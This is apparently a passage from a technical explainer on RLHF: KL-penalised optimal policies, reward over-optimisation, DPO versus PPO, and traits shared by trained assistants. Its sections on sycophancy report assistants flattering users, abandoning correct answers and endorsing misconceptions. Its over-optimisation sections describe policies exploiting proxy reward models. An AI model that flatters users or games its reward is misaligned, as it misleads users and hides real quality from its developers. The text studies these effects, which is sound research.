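π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

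The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), leaves, for each prompt:

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the only optimal policy.

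Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

In this formula, β is the gap in score that multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e, or about 2.7. Halving β squares the multiplier for any given gap. An answer that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability, whatever its score.

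Now suppose that the reward model has matched the annotators perfectly, and that a share p of them prefer a to b. The gap in score is ln(p / (1 − p)), so reinforcement learning multiplies the starting odds by:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model gives a and b equally often and 55% of annotators prefer a, the ideal policy at β = 1 also chooses a over b 55% of the time. At β = 0.25, it chooses a 69% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds in favour of a would be more than 20,000 to 1.

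With β that small, a real training run normally ends long before it reaches the ideal solution. The finished policy then depends on when the developer stopped training and on code-level settings that the formula leaves out.

### When two reward models disagree

A small example shows how β affects a disagreement between two reward models. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reward model one scores them 0, 1 and 2, and reward model two scores them 0, 2 and 1. Both rank A last and disagree only about the order of B and C. Equally accurate reward models often disagree in this way on new answers.

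For reward model one at β = 1, the three multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing each product by this total gives the second row of this table, and the other rows follow the same way.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward model one, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
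| Reward model two, β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Reward model one, β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Reward model two, β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the starting policy still has a lot of influence. Reward model one scores C highest, but B remains more common than C because it was three times as likely at the start. At β = 0.25, each policy nearly always gives the answer that its own reward model scores highest.

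The total variation distance measures how far apart two policies are:

TV = ½ · Σ |π₁(y) − π₂(y)|

It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no answers in common. Between the two trained policies, it is 0.34 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.25. If one user asks the first assistant and another user asks the second, they get the same answer 36% of the time at β = 1 and 6% of the time at β = 0.25. The reward models are the same in both cases. Weaker restraint alone has turned a one-point disagreement about two answers into assistants that behave differently. (Each assistant has also lost most of its variety.)

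### Over-optimisation

The same three answers can illustrate over-optimisation. Suppose reward model two accurately reflects what people want, but the developer uses reward model one for training.

| | Average score from reward model one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.05 |

The score the developer sees keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. At first, training mostly takes probability away from A, which both reward models score lowest. Later it mostly moves probability from B to C, which only reward model one scores higher than B.

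Measuring this in a language model requires the true quality of its answers at many points during training, and human judgments would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the policy's gold score.

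The gold score rose and then fell. The team measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), and found that two simple curves fitted the average gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · log d)

In both formulas, a describes the initial improvement and b describes how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b) and the PPO curve at d = e^(a/b − 1). According to the PPO curve, a policy at about 2.7 times the peak's distance is no better than it was before training. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that its predictions held for up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

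Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further from its starting point before its gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the large proxies barely beat chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one.

These averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. Gao and colleagues show what best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy gave this 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a long sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. This is higher than the sponge's gold score, so the gold reward model can also misjudge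 answers.

Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the shape of the curves. One is noise. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. The expected true gain is only this fraction of the gain in proxy score:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes the proxy's score too high, but it can't make the true reward fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the comparisons, such as very long ones when the proxy has learned to reward length.

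In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. It worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and most of their runs used no KL penalty. If the result holds more widely, a developer who chooses β is mainly choosing how far the policy moves from its starting point.

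Later work has found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. The effect of model size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance. For DPO and similar methods, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

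The original experiments also left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit but does raise the risk of over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons increases the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7 units.

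Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds slightly more than going from 6,000 to 60,000. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, and plain log M explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer with the two larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they have not tested the formula on PPO.

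### Collecting new comparisons during training

As training moves the policy away from the answers in the original comparisons, the reward model becomes less reliable. One remedy, which Anthropic used in its weekly updates, is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers. The new comparisons provide evidence about these answers, including those that the reward model scored too highly.

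Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose that the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, and that each round behaves like a fresh start with a new reward model. Adding up k stretches of length d/k gives:

R = k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The gain over a single round is b · d · log k, which is largest when the policy travels far and the reward model is easy to exploit. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The calculation must fail for very large k, because the gain would otherwise grow without limit. The extra rounds also do not remove the loss from ordinary noise, which this account attributes to a.

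For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained a series of chat models, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. As the chat model improved, its answers changed, so the team gathered new comparisons using the latest version to keep the reward model accurate. The early versions learned from the best of several sampled answers, and the team used PPO only at the end. At one point, the team trained each version only on answers from the version before it, and RLHF-V3 became worse at writing rhyming lines. To fix this, the team brought back the best answers from earlier versions.

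In these rounds, each policy determines which answers annotators see next, so the final result depends on what happened in earlier rounds. In the three-answer example, suppose that people actually prefer C to B. At β = 0.25, the policy trained on reward model two gives B 99% of the time. If the developer samples two answers from this policy for an annotator to compare, the pair will be B and C only about 1.2% of the time, compared with 10% for the policy trained on reward model one, so the team using reward model two gets less of the evidence that would correct its mistake.

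The effect is weaker in practice because real answers are more varied, and developers can also include answers from other models. But a difference in the first round, even one due to chance, changes the second round's comparisons, which change the second reward model, and so on. Rerunning the whole process would require asking people to compare new answers, because their original comparisons would no longer match the policy in training.

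### PPO and DPO

DPO uses the formula for the ideal solution in reverse. If π* is the best policy for some reward, then the difference in reward between two answers is:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · [log(π*(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π*(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]

Z(x) has cancelled again. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*. If annotators preferred y₁, the loss is:

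loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))])

DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. It has the same ideal solution as PPO with a reward model under four assumptions, none of which real training satisfies perfectly: the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices, the comparisons cover all the relevant answers, the policy can represent any set of probabilities, and both methods reach their optimum.

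The clearest problem is coverage, because the DPO loss depends only on how training changes the odds between the two compared answers. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start at 20%, and training reduces them to 10% and 0.2%. The loss is lower because the odds have risen from 1:1 to 50:1, but the preferred answer is now half as likely and nearly 30% of the probability has moved to other answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three answers, in which a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time can minimise the DPO loss even though the starting model never gives that answer. PPO would not produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy samples.

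A related difficulty is that when only one annotator has judged a pair, the data don't show how strong the preference is, so the loss keeps falling as the odds in favour of the preferred answer grow. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred answers could end up with almost no probability.

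Yang and colleagues also argue that the equivalence fails when the starting model is bad enough. Suppose it gives the worse of two answers 100 times as often as the better one, and the better answer scores one point higher. At β = 0.25, the ideal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, so it still gives the worse answer 1.8 times as often. Their claim that RLHF and DPO then have fundamentally different objectives seems too strong. The derivation of DPO doesn't require the ideal policy to prefer the better answer, and with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at those same odds of 1.8 to 1. Their practical warning still holds for DPO, because its loss can fall steadily while the policy continues to give the worse answer more often.

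*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also finds that the two methods match when the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every answer, but generally not in a language model, where all answers share the same weights. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that the policy has a harder task under DPO than a reward model does, because it has to build into its probability for each token the same information that a reward model only needs for scoring whole answers. But DPO can have the advantage if the reward model is too limited to represent what people want, because PPO then trains the policy on the reward model's errors, a step DPO avoids.

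PPO also learns from new answers that the model generates throughout training, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports a clear advantage for methods that sample from the current policy. Differences in the coverage or quality of the fixed data did not fully explain the gap, and larger policies did not seem to close it. The policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good answers.

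Developers can give DPO some of this advantage by generating new pairs during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version that copies the latest weights to the answer-generating model every s steps. This version is fully online when s = 1 and moves closer to ordinary DPO as s increases, so PPO and DPO differ partly in how often developers choose to sample new answers.

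Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret when each team uses its own model, data and code. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented many algorithms in one codebase and used them to train the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics. Its reinforcement learning method was SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, so the study compares DPO with a relative of PPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the starting model from the loss and adjusts for answer length. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems each model answered correctly.

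| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – |

For the smaller model, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points, far more than the variation of about 0.6 points between seeds. SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Training updated only a small set of added weights in the larger model, but a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this did not cause the reversal. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared 17 algorithms across 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it used a single model size, so it could not have shown such a change.

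Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds for each. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than plain DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Much of the difference between methods may have been about format. Five methods that were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems.

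These results all come from problems with checkable answers, where over-optimising a model of human taste is not an issue, so they are little help in judging which method produces the more likeable assistant. PPO has also outperformed DPO in controlled tests on preference data, but given the reversal with model size, any ranking may not carry over to a much larger system.

DPO may be more repeatable than PPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and comparing the changes in the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For models trained to be more helpful, the similarity averaged 0.998 with DPO and 0.925 with PPO. The researchers also trained models to be less helpful and combined the two sets of changes into a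 single "helpfulness" direction. Across seeds, these directions had a similarity of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO.

Three seeds is a small sample, and models with different weights can still behave alike. The researchers suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. Sampling probably contributes too, because a new seed changes the text that PPO trains on, whereas with DPO it changes only the order of the text.

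## Traits that most trained assistants share

Nearly every assistant, whichever company trained it, agrees with users too readily, writes long and heavily formatted answers, and tends to repeat itself when people ask the same open-ended question again. Assistants from different companies also resemble one another. Traits this widespread must come from something that many training pipelines share, rather than from one team's contractors or one random seed.

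### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers said they didn't think an answer was right and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If the user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might analyse it as Plath's, even though it could name the real poet when asked.

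All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team checked whether annotators prefer answers that agree with the user. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can enlarge even an effect of that size.

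The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased in the assistant during reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to select the best of several answers reduced others. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

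Agreement is often the right response. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this method to three sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

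| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, much of the preference was for agreement that the user's claim deserved. A reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. The last column shows that people's preference for undeserved agreement varies a good deal with who they are and how the developer asks them.

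AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress those values. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges were told to emphasise them, a modest effect given that the researchers had picked the values for this purpose.

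*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training to find where sycophancy appears. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. All figures are percentages.

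| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
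| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On the personal-advice test, all three models had nearly reached their final scores by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows. There were between 7 and 43 demonstrations for every preference example. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from base training and demonstrations, and that preference training has a secondary, inconsistent effect.

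The summary figure, that models had at least 85% of their final sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, somewhat overstates how early sycophancy develops. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had covered only 68% of the distance from that baseline to its final score. Its biggest jump on this test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

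Other companies' assistants, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the demonstrations, a problem the researchers acknowledge but could not resolve. These models may therefore have picked up annotators' preference for agreement indirectly. Results from three models of up to 8 billion parameters also can't show how much preference training adds to this tendency in other models. In the GPT-4o episode, changes to the reward apparently added a great deal.

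### Length and formatting

Assistants usually write longer answers after reinforcement learning than before it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward comes from length alone. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of data: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on Stack Exchange, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. Those automatic preferences came from instructing a language model to write a good or a bad answer, without anyone comparing the results.

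To separate length from everything else, the team sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, only this formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long, and the team set L above the starting model's average length.

| | Human choices | Upvotes | Automatic preferences |
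|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On the human-choice data, answers from length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference, because padding and repetition would take the policy far from its starting point, whereas fuller description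 would not. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate on this data fell to 53%.

"A Long Way to Go" traces most of the growth in answer length to the reward models. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation for the human choices, but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For the automatic preferences, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. Tripling the KL penalty kept answers on the human-choice data to 120 tokens, but eliminated most of the gain in reward.

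A long answer can also be vague, and a reward model might favour it for either reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. The method rewrites an answer to mention many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them, then writes a concrete version of roughly the same length. If a reward model prefers the vague version, length can't be the reason.

Formatting habits arise in a similar way. The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained wrote far more lists, although annotators hadn't preferred them. A model can also learn another assistant's formatting from demonstrations alone. A developer who notices these habits can train against them, for instance with comparisons that favour concise answers.

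### Loss of variety

An assistant asked for a story many times is more likely than a base model to write versions of the same one. Robert Kirk and colleagues showed in 2023 that RLHF produces less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning, a result cited in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a newer study by Liu that found a similar pattern: supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After the full training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have one right answer, so some of this agreement is desirable. It is harder to justify when several answers are equally valid, and *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that chat models put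 too much probability on a few of the valid numbers in such cases.

A weak KL penalty explains part of the loss, because it lets an answer with a slightly higher score crowd out the rest. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues add a cause that lies in the comparisons themselves, which they call typicality bias: annotators tend to prefer familiar text. Suppose the reward is the answer's real quality, q, plus a small bonus for being likely under the starting model:

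r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

If all the answers are equally good, the second factor makes no difference, and training raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. For example, a model might compare time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. With α = 0.1, annotators would choose the river over the thief only 51.3% of the time, a preference too slight for anyone to notice. At β = 0.1, the power is 2, and the river's share rises to 66%. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the power is 6, and the river's share rises to 95% if training reaches the ideal policy.

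Some repetition comes from particular documents in the post-training data rather than from annotators' tastes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. More comparisons, or a stronger KL penalty, would not remove a habit that the model had already learned from the demonstrations.

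Some of the missing variety can be recovered without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method from Zhang and colleagues in which the user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this does about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities, or slightly worse, so the probabilities may not be what helps.

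Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors on 12 topics, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not check the quality of the metaphors.

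### Likeness between companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often settle on the same idea when answering open-ended requests. If each company's training narrowed its assistant's answers in a random direction, the assistants might settle on different ideas. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity.

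Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a social media page.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is easy to beat, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share was about 61%. The models do converge, but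 less than one would conclude from the original figures.

The study's best-known example has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues described metaphors about time as falling into two main groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, 90% of the original answers compared time to a river and only about 3% to weaving. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the pooled answers from 15 newer assistants from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The answers were more concentrated than the original description implied, but time was one of the least varied of 12 topics.

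### Four possible causes of the likeness

Assistants from different companies may behave alike because the companies' annotators have similar tastes, their base models learned from similar web pages, they train on one another's outputs, or their reward models share the same biases. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open, since the companies keep the details of their training secret. Experiments on open models can at least test which of these causes are enough to produce the similarity.

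**Web text** probably explains many of the shared starting points. Before any assistant training, the three base models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user's opinion 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1% of the time. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may only be reflecting its training text. But base models trained on largely similar text can differ in what they favour, as the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" showed. Web text alone also doesn't explain why answers become less varied after the base stage.

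**Human taste** is a weaker explanation for length and agreement than it first appears. Length grew under PPO even when no person had compared the answers, and the preference for agreement nearly disappeared in Community Alignment. A taste for familiar text is a more promising explanation, particularly in combination with shared web text. It would push all companies' assistants towards whatever is already common, and similar web text makes the same answers common in every base model. Random quirks in reward models would tend to make the assistants differ, because each would amplify something different.

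**Training on shared outputs** can make models alike, as the experiment with Llama and Gemma models trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues showed. It is unclear how much this contributes to the similarity of commercial assistants. DeepSeek-V3's similarity to GPT-4o was 0.81, which would fit with DeepSeek having trained on OpenAI's outputs, but it was about as similar to one of the Qwen models (0.82).

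Reward models could spread a bias if several companies used the same one, or if different ones shared the same errors. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The two matched less well for answers that people rated about equally. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the ratings cover a narrower range. Still, when a reward model scores some equally good answers above others, training pushes the policy towards dropping some of them. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained encouraged the same broad habits even when they ranked different answers first. That would explain a shared manner better than it would explain identical phrases.

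AI judges may strengthen this effect. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that they favour longer answers, their own writing, and the output of related models. The study itself found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, there is less reason to fear that each generation of judges will reward blander text than the last.

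To separate the four causes properly, researchers would have to train several base models on every combination of demonstrations and reward models. They would also need human answers to the same requests, to see how much people's answers vary. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### What recurs and what still varies

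These shared traits make the results of RLHF partly reproducible. A team with none of OpenAI's data could expect almost any version of the pipeline to produce an assistant that agrees too readily, writes at length and repeats the same ideas. Such an assistant could pass for a commercial one in a short conversation, but probably not in a longer one, because each company's assistant still has a recognisable style.

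A shared trait can also be much stronger in one situation than in another. The three final models in the study by Yang and colleagues sided with the user's opinion at similar rates, between 91.7% and 93.5%, but abandoned a correct answer at rates ranging from 42.6% to 67.9%. In Tülu 3, preference training made the model 5.8 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer but 7.2 points more likely to side with the user's opinion. Because the three recipes differed, deliberate choices may account for all of these gaps. Only reruns of a single recipe can show how much the finer details of behaviour depend on chance.

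## How far repeated runs of the same recipe differ

When a developer reruns a recipe on the same base model, a new random seed changes the order of the demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, the order of the comparisons in reward-model training, and the initial weights of the reward model's scalar head. Most of the randomness enters in reinforcement learning, where the seed affects which tokens the policy samples, and a run that samples a million answers of 50 tokens each involves 50 million random choices.

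The annotators' comparisons normally stay the same in a rerun, so reruns show only part of what chance could have changed.

### Why the same seed can give a different model

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the randomness, because rounding can make a total depend on the order in which its terms are added, as in the earlier example of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. Graphics processors (GPUs) often split a long sum into parts, and the split can depend on how busy the processor is with other work.

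*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a model's outputs vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size rises and falls with the number of other users, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A common explanation is instead that the parts of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the post's warning that the batch-size problem also occurs on other kinds of processor.

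In the main test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the team gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error can decide between them, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The team then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but the program ran more slowly.

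These differences matter more when a model trains on its own samples. Suppose rounding changes one sampled token in a million. If InstructGPT's 256,000 sampled answers had averaged 200 tokens each, about 51 tokens would have changed. Each change affects the rest of the answer, then its score, the weight update, and the probabilities behind every later sample. Two runs with the same seed can therefore train on different text.

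Many teams also use one program to sample answers quickly and another to compute the updates. If the two programs add numbers in different orders, they compute slightly different probabilities for the tokens the policy sampled, so PPO starts from the wrong probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* warns that this mismatch can arise just from splitting a model across different numbers of GPUs, and can make training collapse.

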